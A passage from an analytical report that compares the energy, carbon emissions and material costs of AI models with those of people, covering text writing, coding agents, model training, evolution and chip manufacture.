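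*Greening GenAI* cites an estimate closer to ordinary use, 3.91 watt-hours for a model to write a reply of about 5,000 tokens. That is 2.8 joules per token, or 5.6 joules per word at two tokens per word. By this estimate, the model uses about as much energy per word as the brain of a person talking, and about one-fortieth as much as the brain of a person writing.

Neither number measures the quality of the words. An editor would cut or rewrite much of what people say aloud, and a model may need several tries to produce a usable paragraph. The comparison is fairest for routine text that either a person or a model could write acceptably, such as a product description or a meeting summary.

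### A page and a picture

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare whole pages. They released the first version of their paper in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and counted greenhouse-gas emissions, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, instead of energy.

The estimate for ChatGPT starts from an informal online figure of 0.38 grams per query. It then adds a share of the 552 tonnes emitted in training GPT-3, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and answered 10 million queries a day. This share was 1.84 grams, for a total of 2.2 grams. The estimate for BLOOM, an open model slightly larger than GPT-3, was 1.6 grams. These estimates include hardware and electricity but exclude the engineers who built the systems, just as the estimate for a human writer excludes the writer's parents.

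The study's estimate for a human writer divides the average American's annual emissions of 15 tonnes by the hours in a year, which gives 1.7 kilograms an hour. A 250-word page takes 50 minutes to write, so it emits about 1,400 grams. For an Indian writer, at 1.9 tonnes a year, the page emits 180 grams. The study reports that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page. Dividing the figures above gives 80 to 880 times, so the reported range looks somewhat high, but not by enough to change the conclusion that AI emits less.

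The figures for pictures are rougher. Tomlinson and colleagues divided the average price of an illustration, $200, by an illustrator's hourly rate of $62.50 to get 3.2 hours of work. By their estimate, an American emits 5,500 grams in that time and an Indian 690. For the image generator Midjourney, they relied on a remark by its chief executive about how many operations an image takes, and got 1.9 grams. They gave DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, the same 2.2 grams as ChatGPT because they believed the two shared an underlying engine. On these figures, AI emits 310 to 2,900 times less per image than a human illustrator.

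Stefan Pauliuk, an industrial ecologist, criticized the method in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*. He expected AI to do better per page in any case, but thought the study fell well short of the standards of life-cycle assessment. His main objection was that an average person's footprint includes holiday travel, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with writing a page. He would count the writer's food and the office space used. He added that people often generate many AI drafts and keep one, whereas a human rate of 300 words an hour already allows for corrections. The study also left out much of the machine's hardware, including memory, network switches, cooling and buildings.

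The first objection makes the most difference. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that the writer's laptop emits 27 grams during the 50 minutes. If only the laptop's emissions are counted for the person, ChatGPT's advantage falls from about 640 times to 12, and a dozen discarded drafts would cancel it. Leaving out hardware manufacture matters much less. In a follow-up, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) doubled the machine's operating emissions to allow for manufacture. That would reduce an advantage of 640 times to about 320.

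The follow-up also estimates energy, so the comparison can be redone at several boundaries. Ren and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters uses 19.5 watt-hours to write a 500-word page, including cooling but not training. This seems high for a current service. It implies about 54 joules per token for the GPUs alone, more than two and a half times what the single-user H200 above would need, so the servers were probably lightly loaded. The estimate from *Greening GenAI* gives about 0.5 watt-hours for the same page, which Ren and colleagues assume is 667 tokens long. A person writing 300 words an hour would take 100 minutes to write it.

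| What is counted for the person | Energy for 500 words | Multiple of 19.5 Wh | Multiple of 0.5 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 W | 33 Wh | 1.7 | 65 |
| Brain and a 75 W laptop | 160 Wh | 8 | 320 |
| Whole body, 96 to 144 W | 160 to 240 Wh | 8 to 12 | 320 to 480 |
| An American's home electricity | 850 Wh | 44 | 1,700 |
| An American's total primary energy | 16,800 Wh | 860 | 34,000 |

The model is more efficient in every row, but the ratio ranges from less than 2 to tens of thousands. Ren and colleagues' energy ratio is 44 for the United States but only 3.4 for India, where homes use far less electricity. Indian writers don't think more efficiently than American ones, so most of a ratio like 44 or 860 comes from how people live rather than how efficiently they write.

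Ren and colleagues defend counting more than the brain's energy use. They argue that a wage supports a worker's whole life, not just the calories burned while typing, and that environmental accounting should follow the same principle. Applied strictly, this would raise the person's figure further, because a full year's energy use would be divided among about 2,000 paid hours instead of all 8,760. But a writer who loses a commission to a chatbot still uses energy to heat the house. The wage principle is suited to estimating what it takes to maintain a workforce, while the laptop's energy use gives a closer estimate of the energy saved by handing one page to a machine.

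The time people spend using the machine also reduces the ratio. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that an American who takes a minute to type a request and then waits four seconds accounts for 30 grams of carbon emissions, about 15 times as much as the AI's reply. They leave out revision on the grounds that both kinds of text need it. If the user also spends ten minutes checking and correcting the page, the same method adds about 285 grams, and the total saving falls to a factor of between four and five, roughly the same as the saving in time. When a person's whole footprint is counted, the machine's own energy use hardly affects the saving, which depends almost entirely on how many minutes people still spend on the page.

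### Chat replies and long reasoning

Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt is still one of the few figures a developer has measured on its own service. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, give a range of 0.24 to 0.31 watt-hours for published medians. A brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds. Many people would take longer than that to read a chatbot's reply, and writing it would take them longer still.

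Some replies use far more energy than the median, though. *Greening GenAI* cites an estimate of 0.43 watt-hours for a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o and more than 33 watt-hours for one to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers. Popular Science's *Certain AI prompts generate 50x more CO₂ than others* covers a 2025 test in which reasoning models generated an average of 543.5 tokens per question. Some prompts in that test caused up to 50 times the emissions of others.

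Hidden reasoning raises the energy per useful word, because the user reads only the answer. At 2.8 joules per token, a model would have to generate about 43,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning, to use the 33 watt-hours that a brain uses in writing a 500-word page. Most pages need fewer tokens, but a difficult one could plausibly need that many. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is also 33 watt-hours, for a single prompt. Such a reply may be worth the energy if it solves a problem that would take a person an afternoon, but a person's brain would use less energy to write a short email.

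Extra reasoning also has diminishing returns. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100 mathematics problems and made it criticise and revise its own answers. With one pass, the model used an estimated 0.22 watt-hours and got 44% right. With three passes, it used 0.62 watt-hours and got 59% right, and further passes brought no measurable gain. The larger GPT-4.1 used 0.97 watt-hours and got 60% right in a single pass. The small model with three passes was almost as accurate as the large one and used about a third less energy.

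### Programs that work

Programming makes a stricter test than prose because software either passes its tests or doesn't. If each attempt uses energy E and succeeds with probability p, the energy per success is on average

E(success) = E / p

For the mathematics problems, the formula gives 0.5 watt-hours per correct answer after one pass and 1.05 after three. It assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. In practice, a model that fails on a hard problem will often fail on it again, so if a model uses little energy per attempt, its low energy per success may reflect only the easy problems.

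Ruf and colleagues ran a second experiment with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, reading files, editing code and running it. The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs reported in open-source Python software. The agent had to fix the code so that a set of failing tests passed. Ruf and colleagues gave each of three models the first 50 tasks, nearly all from the web framework Django, and excluded a few that didn't run to completion. The last three columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming 20 watts for a brain and 120 for a body.

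| Model | Energy per task | Tasks solved | Energy per solved task | Same energy in a brain | Same energy in a body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3 Wh | 25% | 9 Wh | 28 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 29 Wh | 81% | 36 Wh | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 Wh | 69% | 60 Wh | 3 hours | 30 minutes |

The small model appears to use the least energy per repair even when its failed attempts are counted, but it left three-quarters of the faults unrepaired. Whether an agent uses less energy than a programmer depends on how long the programmer would take. Someone who takes four hours to find and fix a fault would use 80 watt-hours in the brain alone, more than any of the three agents. A maintainer who makes a one-line correction in ten minutes uses about 3 watt-hours in the brain and 20 in the body, so the two stronger agents would use more energy by either measure.

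These estimates are lower bounds on the agents' energy use. They count only the energy used to write tokens, but more than 99% of the tokens in the experiment were ones the model read, such as source code, error messages and its own earlier steps. They also leave out the energy used by the computers that ran the tests. Reading takes much less energy per token than writing, so the true figures aren't a hundred times higher, but this experiment isn't enough to determine how much higher they are.

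Direct measurements exist for small models on ordinary devices. *AgentStop* (2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on similar programming tasks. A task could take 8 to 10 minutes and 50 to 60 calls to the model. A failed task wasted an average of 3.0 watt-hours, compared with 0.35 for a failed attempt to answer a question from the web. Nearly 60% of the energy went into the first ten steps, so abandoning a hopeless task saves much energy only if it happens early. Using several agents doesn't usually save energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several arrangements on 15 combinations of task and hardware. The simplest arrangement used the least energy in 11 of them, and the multi-agent arrangement never used the least.

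Work that passes the tests isn't always good enough for an employer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a trial from November 2026 in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. When a person has to finish or redo the work, the energy that person uses should also count towards the machine's total.

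The program also uses energy every time it runs. If a correction makes a server draw one watt more than necessary, it wastes 8.8 kilowatt-hours over a year, about 145 times the energy Opus 4.6 used per solved task. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that compare how much energy human-written and model-written code uses when it runs. The results depend heavily on the task. In one comparison, at least one small language model equalled or beat the baseline set by people and larger models on 79 of 150 problems. In other cases, the generated code used more energy than human solutions. According to the review, energy and correctness have to be judged together, because an incorrect program can use very little energy.

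### An engineer's ten weeks with an agent

To study agents in everyday use, Vartziotis and colleagues collected the records of one engineer who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, between June and August 2026. The engineer made 752 task requests, and the agent's calls to the model added up to 993 million tokens. The model wrote only 0.4% of those tokens. About 95% were cached context, meaning earlier parts of the conversation that the system had already processed and stored. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the model read about 260 cached tokens for each token it wrote.

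The energy estimate depends almost entirely on how much energy this rereading uses. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator, counts the energy for written tokens but not for the context, and gives 10 kilowatt-hours for the ten weeks. Vartziotis and colleagues built an estimator that leaves out the energy of first processing a cached token but counts the energy of reading its entry in the key-value cache each time the model writes a new token. Its central estimate is 248 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 105 to 585. About 90% of the computing energy goes into these cache reads, which batching doesn't reduce.

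The larger figure is uncertain. The developers of the underlying model checked it against requests of about 500 tokens, but a typical request here had over 150,000 tokens of context. Vartziotis and colleagues place their estimate at or towards the high end of the plausible range. Using an H100's known energy use per bit read from memory would lower the estimate by up to a factor of about three. But the EcoLogits estimate is almost certainly too low, because reading a long cache must use some energy. When Vartziotis and colleagues timed three open models, the time per written token grew almost linearly with context length.

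Dividing both totals by the 752 requests gives an average of 13 or 330 watt-hours per request, which is 55 or nearly 1,400 times the energy used by Google's median chat prompt. The largest requests must have used several times more than the average. The table shows how long a person would take to use the same energy.

| What is counted for the person | Low estimate, 13 Wh | High estimate, 330 Wh |
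|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 W | 40 minutes | 16.5 hours |
| Whole body, 120 W | 7 minutes | 2.75 hours |
| An American's total primary energy, 9,300 W | 5 seconds | 2 minutes |

Suppose one of these requests produced software that would have taken the engineer an eight-hour day. The engineer's brain would have used 160 watt-hours and the whole body about 960. By the low estimate, the agent uses far less than either. By the high estimate, it uses twice as much as the brain and a third as much as the body. If the request saved only half an hour, then by the high estimate the agent would use more than the whole body too. Many of the requests were probably closer to this smaller size, since the agent used no tools in 46% of them.

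The engineer was also working the whole time, so the agent's energy use added to the engineer's rather than replacing it. Over a working day the agent used 0.19 or 4.9 kilowatt-hours. To offset the higher figure, it would have to save about 41 hours of work a day if only the 120 watts used by a person's body are counted, but only 32 minutes if an American's total energy use is counted. People can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether agents are wasteful, because they disagree about which of a person's energy to count.

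Some of the agent's energy is easy to save. The context grew about fivefold during a session, mostly with material from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task in a new session would have cut the total by about 60%. That is an upper limit, because the agent would sometimes have had to look up information from earlier tasks again.

### The falling cost of a given result

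All these figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman on the cost of reaching a given score in five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). The prices of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell that fast.

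Other estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, including 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual rate at 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

Price is only a rough guide to energy use, because electricity is a small part of what customers pay for. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, the initial cost comes to $7.6 billion a year. Even if the entire operating budget went on electricity, that would be only about a tenth of the annual total. Prices can also fall without any saving in energy, either because competitors accept lower margins or because a company subsidises its prices to attract users,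 as Ren and colleagues suspect OpenAI has done.

After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, *The Price of Progress* attributes about a threefold annual decline in price to better algorithms, which need less computing for the same score. If the energy efficiency of AI chips also improves by 40% a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, the energy needed for a given score falls about fourfold a year. This rough calculation suggests that energy per result is falling quickly, though much more slowly than price.

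At that rate, a task that takes 330 watt-hours today would take about 80 in a year and 20 in two years, less than a brain uses in an hour or so. The saving applies only if people keep asking for the same result and use the model that can deliver it with the least energy. Many will choose a stronger model. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that the same ten weeks of work would take about ten times as much energy if done entirely on Anthropic's large Opus model as on the small Haiku.

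## The energy cost of learning

Most of these figures for finished tasks leave out the energy used to acquire the skill. In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Sam Altman argued that people also use energy to acquire skills, saying that training a human takes "20 years of life, and all of the food you eat" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He thought it fairer to compare the energy a person and a trained model each use to answer a question, and said that AI had probably "already caught up" by that measure. The estimates in the previous section support his claim for routine text, but less clearly for long programming jobs. *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the remark.

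Training a leading model uses thousands of times more energy than a person's body does in 20 years. But millions of people can then use the same model, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

### Twenty years of food

A 20-watt brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. The whole body, at about 100 watts, uses 17.5 megawatt-hours over the same period, which is closer to what Altman meant by "all of the food."

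Producing the food takes energy too. A common rule of thumb for the United States is ten units of fuel for every unit of food energy, which would add 175 megawatt-hours over 20 years. That is plausible, as it would be about 11% of an American's total primary energy use over the same period, which is about 1,620 megawatt-hours by Epoch AI's national figures. This total is also an upper bound on the energy used to raise an American.

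### What a training run uses

The best-documented estimate for a recent large model is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million hours of H100 chip time. At their maximum power of 700 watts each, the chips alone could have used 172 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for other computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because chips usually draw less than their maximum. The result is about 310 gigawatt-hours.

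The number of chip-hours is uncertain because it depends on xAI's vague public statements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that training Grok 4 emitted about 73,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about half of Epoch AI's estimate of 150,000. The trade publication OGN also gives 310 gigawatt-hours for the largest of 283 models in an International Energy Agency dataset, but this is probably the same estimate for the same model, so it isn't independent confirmation.

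Minde, of the Swedish research institute RISE, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 50 gigawatt-hours. He assumes that 25,000 A100 chips ran for 100 days in servers that drew 6.5 kilowatts each. With eight chips to a server, the total power is about 20 megawatts. OGN's estimate is 42.4 gigawatt-hours.

A figure of 50,000 kilowatt-hours for training GPT-4 also circulates, but it is almost certainly about a thousand times too low. Minde's servers would have used that much in two and a half hours, and MIT cites about 26 times as much, 1,287 megawatt-hours, for GPT-3, an earlier and smaller model. Somebody probably wrote kilowatt-hours instead of megawatt-hours, since 50 gigawatt-hours is 50,000 megawatt-hours. The mistake would make training a model and raising a person look nearly equal in energy use, because three people's bodies use about 50,000 kilowatt-hours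 in 20 years.

The table shows how many people could live for 20 years on the energy used to train each model.

| What is counted for the person | Energy over 20 years | People per GPT-4 (42.4 GWh) | People per Grok 4 (310 GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 W | 3.5 MWh | 12,000 | 88,000 |
| Whole body, 100 W | 17.5 MWh | 2,400 | 18,000 |
| Body and food production | about 190 MWh | 220 | 1,600 |
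| An American's total primary energy | 1,620 MWh | 26 | 190 |

The last two rows understate the model's share because they compare mostly fuel with electricity. Counting the fuel needed to generate that electricity would roughly double or triple the numbers of people.

The final training run is only part of a model's development, because companies also run many experiments and train models that they never release. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final runs account for less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same is true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,240 gigawatt-hours. Human training has failures too, at least for rare skills. To produce one world-class Go player, a country has to teach many children who will never reach that level.

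The leading models of late 2026 probably took more energy to train than Grok 4. Ostrovsky writes that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year and could reach 10 gigawatts by 2030. But developers disclose little about their newest models, and some train capable models with much less energy. Stanford HAI estimates that training DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from 2024, produced 597 tons of carbon emissions, almost the same as training GPT-3 four years earlier.

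Olin-Ammentorp estimates what size of model takes as much energy to train as a person uses in 25 years of life. He counts the whole body's power use, 100 watts, because a person uses the whole body to gather information. The total is 22 megawatt-hours, which he calculates is the energy needed to train a model with about 10 billion parameters.

This result depends on how much text the model is trained on. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, with two used to make a prediction and four to calculate corrections to the parameters. At a realistic trillion FLOP per joule, 22 megawatt-hours can train a 10-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens. With ten times as much text, the same model would need the energy budget of ten people. Olin-Ammentorp's estimate still shows that a model with the same energy budget as a person would be far smaller than today's leading models.

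### Sharing the cost among copies

Ostrovsky puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly a billion in June 2026. If 100 million people used a model that took 310 gigawatt-hours to train, each user's share would be 3.1 kilowatt-hours, about what a human body uses in 31 hours. Andy Masley argues on similar grounds in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* that journalists are wrong to compare a training run with one person's activities. He would compare it with making other products that hundreds of millions of people use.

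A user's share of training isn't directly comparable with a person's education, because the model does only some of what an educated person can do. Comparing the two task by task avoids this problem. Let T be the energy used to develop the model, e the energy it uses per task, and h the energy counted for a person doing the same task. The model breaks even after M tasks, where

M = T / (h − e)

Suppose the task takes a person ten minutes. The person used 17.5 megawatt-hours growing up and will work 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, which works out to 219 watt-hours of training per hour of work. The share for a ten-minute task is 36 watt-hours, and the body uses another 17 during the task, for a total of 53. Suppose the model uses 3 watt-hours per task, about a dozen times Google's median for a chat prompt, and took 1,240 gigawatt-hours to develop, including experiments. Its energy use per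 task, including development, would then match the person's after about 25 billion tasks.

Offsetting the training energy would take 25 billion tasks. With 100 million users, that is 250 tasks each, or about five a week for a year. With a million users, it is 25,000 each, or about 68 a day for a year. A popular model could therefore easily offset its training energy, but an equally large model with few users probably couldn't.

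But the person in this example has already grown up, and using a model doesn't recover the energy that took. Compared with only the 3.3 watt-hours the brain uses during the ten minutes, the model saves 0.3 watt-hours per task. Breaking even would take nearly 4 trillion tasks, or about 100 a day for each of 100 million users for a year. So the answer depends mostly on whether the energy used during a person's upbringing is counted as part of their work, which makes more sense for a whole workforce than for a single task. Both calculations also leave out the time users spend writing requests and checking results.

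For popular models, training is a fairly small part of total energy use. Brookings cites estimates that as much as 80 to 90% of the computing used for AI goes into running models. If the rest is training, including it would raise the average energy per task by only 11 to 25%. Stanford HAI writes that within months, a widely used model can use more energy answering queries than it took to train. At 0.42 watt-hours per short query, a model that answered a billion queries a day would take about 100 days to use as much energy as GPT-4's training did.

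A person can use an education for decades, while AI companies replace their best models every few months and have to spread the training energy over a much shorter life. People can also keep learning with little extra energy. Olin-Ammentorp lists ways of learning that take seconds, hours, months or years, all of them on the body's usual 100 watts. A person who learns a new fact in ten seconds uses about 0.3 watt-hours. A language model can use a new fact if someone includes it in the prompt, but it normally does not retain the fact after the conversation ends. Its developers can add knowledge permanently by training it a little further, which takes far less energy than starting again.

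### Counting evolution

Altman also included evolution in the energy humans need to learn. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he counted "the 100 billion people that have ever lived", who learned to avoid predators and do science.

If 100 billion people lived for an average of 30 years at 100 watts, their bodies used about 2.6 million terawatt-hours, more than 8 million times the energy used to train Grok 4. If a model's training energy is divided among its users, the energy of evolution should also be divided among the people who inherited its results. For the roughly 8 billion people now alive, that is about 330 megawatt-hours each, slightly more than a thousandth of the energy used to train Grok 4.

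It is also hard to decide when to start counting the energy used by evolution. Humans inherited most of the brain's design from earlier animals, so a count that starts with the first humans leaves out hundreds of millions of years. And our ancestors used most of their energy to stay alive, which they would have done whether or not their genes improved.

The more serious problem is that language models also benefited from human evolution. People with evolved brains designed them and wrote the text they learn from. People acquire the science in Altman's list mainly through teaching and books rather than genes, and models learn from many of the same books. A comparison that counts the history behind a person's abilities should therefore also count the history behind the training text.

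Writing that text took a lot of energy. Minde puts GPT-4's training text at 13 trillion tokens, or about 6.5 trillion words at two tokens per word. At 240 joules per word, the earlier figure for careful writing, the writers' brains used about 430 gigawatt-hours, roughly ten times the electricity used to train GPT-4. If they wrote as fast as people talk, the total falls to 11 gigawatt-hours. The estimate is crude, because training text includes duplicates and computer-generated pages, and people wrote it for reasons other than training models. Still, it suggests that the human work behind a model could easily have taken as much energy as the training run.

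There are two consistent ways to decide which energy to count. One is to start counting when learning starts, at birth for a person and with random parameters for a model. This excludes the energy that went into producing the person's genome, language and teachers, and the model's program and text. It is the better choice for anyone deciding whether to train another model, because the energy of evolution and culture has already been used and doesn't have to be used again.

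The other way counts everything that made the learner possible. The person's total then includes a share of evolution and culture, and the model's includes a share of the same evolution and culture plus the industry that built its chips. Nobody can calculate these totals precisely, but the model can't appear more efficient just because its human inheritance was left out. Altman's remark mixes the two methods by counting evolution only for the person.

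### Why people need less text

A person also learns language from far less material than a model does. Someone who listened or read for eight hours a day at 200 words a minute would take in about 700 million words in 20 years. GPT-4's training text, at 6.5 trillion words, is more than 9,000 times as long.

Part of the explanation is that people don't learn only from words. A child sees, touches and moves things, asks questions and finds out what happens. The brain also keeps working between sentences. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would do about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 20 years. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 160 times as many. If those models were trained on about as much text as GPT-4, the brain does around 60 times as much computing per word as they do. Carlsmith's range is wide enough to change either ratio by a factor of 100 in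 either direction, but the gap in computing is probably much smaller than the gap in text.

Models also learn more facts than any person does. Steven Byrnes, who took part in the discussion of Cannell's work, guesses in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that even GPT-3 stored 100 times as much information as any human about things like vocabulary, celebrities and insects. This explains some of the extra text models train on, but not all of it, because a ten-year-old speaks fluently after hearing a tiny fraction of what a model reads.

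Evolution may supply the rest, since a newborn's brain already has a structure and a way of learning that suit the world it will live in, while a model starts from random numbers. But the genome has only about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes. By Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate, the brain's synapses store nearly 80,000 times as much. The genome can therefore specify the brain's general layout and learning rules, but it can't contain most of what an adult knows.

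People disagree about how hard those rules would be to reproduce. Some think evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers will take a long time to match. Byrnes mostly disagrees, and thinks a small team could find the important settings by trial and error. If he is right, researchers might close much of the data gap without repeating anything like evolution. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has yet built a system that learns language from as little data as a child does.

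### The ratio of training to running

Byrnes also compares the computing needed to train a mind with the computing needed to run it. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as the engineer's brain does in a year of work. For AI, he cites Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who thought training might take several hundred million times as much computing as a year of running. The ratio for people is about ten million times smaller.

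Karnofsky's figure seems to be extrapolated from the language models of the time, and the gap is smaller for current chatbots. Ostrovsky puts a typical reply at around 10¹⁴ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much computing as a trillion replies. One copy replying every minute would take about 2 million years to produce them. The ratio is then 2 million instead of several hundred million, still five orders of magnitude above the human ratio. Models that reason at length use more computing per reply, which narrows the gap further.

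Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference, but he mentions a possible one from the researcher Carl Shulman. It relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding about how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. If the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counted as parameters, a person would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or more than 9 million years of listening. In Shulman's account, evolution gave our ancestors large brains and very little training because other causes of death kept their lives far shorter than that.

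Byrnes suspects that this is partly true but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's real memory capacity is much smaller than the argument requires. People's skills also level off with practice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have had only a tiny fraction of the ideal training. And the brain's outer layer probably learns so differently from a language model that the Chinchilla law needn't apply to it.

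The number of people a model serves may also matter. A company that expects to run a model for a billion people can save energy overall by training a small model for longer, because each reply then takes less computing. A brain serves only one person, so evolution had no similar reason to favour long training. The high ratio for AI would then be partly a result of developers' choices rather than a sign of how badly their models learn.

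The ratio greatly affects how much energy training might eventually use. Suppose a machine matched the brain at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and drew 1 kilowatt. If it also learned as the brain does, training it would take 20 years' worth of running, or 175 megawatt-hours. That is ten times what a human body uses in the same period, but nearly 1,800 times less than Grok 4's training run. The chips in this example are no better than those of 2026, so all the saving would come from a better way of learning. Byrnes adds that if a single gaming computer could run such a system, as he thinks likely, people could also train one from scratch on ordinary hardware.

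## The materials and manufacture behind chips and people

The estimates so far cover the electricity chips use, but not the resources needed to make them. Making an AI accelerator takes only a few percent of the energy it later uses. Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of its metal use and toxic pollution, and depends on a few companies in a few countries. Raising a person takes more energy and far more land than making an accelerator, but the materials it requires are common, and people can produce most of them almost anywhere.

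### From quartz to a server

The silicon in an accelerator starts as quartz. Furnaces, most of them in China, heat the quartz with carbon to make silicon, which chemical plants in Germany, Japan and the United States then purify. Wafer makers melt the pure silicon, draw out a single crystal and slice it into discs called wafers. The pots that hold the molten silicon are made from exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, produce about half of the world's wafers.

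A chip factory builds circuits in layers over several months. It coats the wafer, projects a pattern onto it with light, etches the pattern into the surface and repeats the cycle dozens of times. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. The factory also needs electricity, very pure water, solvents, acids and specialty gases, some of which are powerful greenhouse gases.

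Large chips waste a lot of this effort. The A100's processor measures 8.26 square centimetres, so a standard wafer has room for only about 60. Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2026), in *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a study for the French environment agency ADEME, estimate the losses with Murphy's model. In this model the share of chips without a defect is

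Y = ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)²

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. They assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre, which makes Y about 0.46, so more than half of the chips would have a defect. The manufacturer can still sell many of these after switching off the damaged parts.

The memory comes from other factories. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States stack eight or more thin memory chips and connect them vertically with copper. TSMC then mounts the stacks beside the processor on a shared piece of silicon. NVIDIA estimates that making a board with eight of its B200 accelerators emits 2,274 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 71 times the board's weight of 32 kilograms. Memory accounts for 49% of those emissions, and processors and other chips for 28%.

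The rest of a data centre contains more ordinary materials. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives the weight of a standard server as 15.8 kilograms, of which 12.3 are iron and its alloys. The building adds concrete, steel, cooling equipment, transformers and copper cable.

Recyclers can recover copper and gold from an old accelerator, but they can't economically turn its silicon back into a chip. Less than a quarter of the world's electronic waste goes to documented recycling. Much of the rest ends up in landfills or informal scrapyards, where people burn cables and dissolve circuit boards in acid.

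### The metals in an accelerator

Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, took an A100 card apart, ground up its components and dissolved samples in acid to find out which elements they contained. Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, list 32 elements from this analysis. The card contains 1,374 grams of copper, 46 of iron, 20 of tin, 13 of silicon, 11 of nickel and only 0.04 of gold. Nearly all the copper is in the heat sink, the metal block that draws heat away from the processor.

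The A100 contains less than 0.02 grams of cobalt and 0.07 grams of lithium, and neither tantalum nor any rare earth is among the 32 elements. Discussions of AI's raw materials often focus on these metals. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, lists all of them, including cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They matter more for other equipment, such as hard drives and backup batteries. Factories also use some elements that don't remain in the finished card.

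Falk, Corrêa and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 used up the working lives of between 1,174 and 8,800 A100 cards, depending on how long each card lasts and how much of its peak speed the training achieves. They calculate that one training run requires the extraction and eventual disposal of about 7 tonnes of toxic elements. By their measurements, nearly 99% of that is copper, which they classify as toxic. The total also includes about 3 kilograms of lead, 170 grams of arsenic and 22 grams of cadmium. The 7-tonne figure assumes that each card lasts one year, and it falls to 2.3 tonnes if each lasts three.

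Minde's account of GPT-4's training gives a similar result. If 25,000 A100s ran for 100 days, they used up the equivalent of about 2,300 cards' three-year lifetimes, and that many cards contain about 3.1 tonnes of copper. Small models need far less copper. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) puts the copper used up by ten training runs for a family of Portuguese-language models at 0.307 kilograms, less than a quarter of what one card contains.

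### Manufacture compared with use

Lees-Perasso and colleagues also estimate how much fuel energy, including uranium, it takes to make an A100. The figure is 1,680 megajoules, and air freight and disposal bring it to about 1,900. The card runs for three years, or 94.6 million seconds, so its embodied energy is equivalent to a steady

1,900 MJ ÷ 94.6 million s ≈ 20 W

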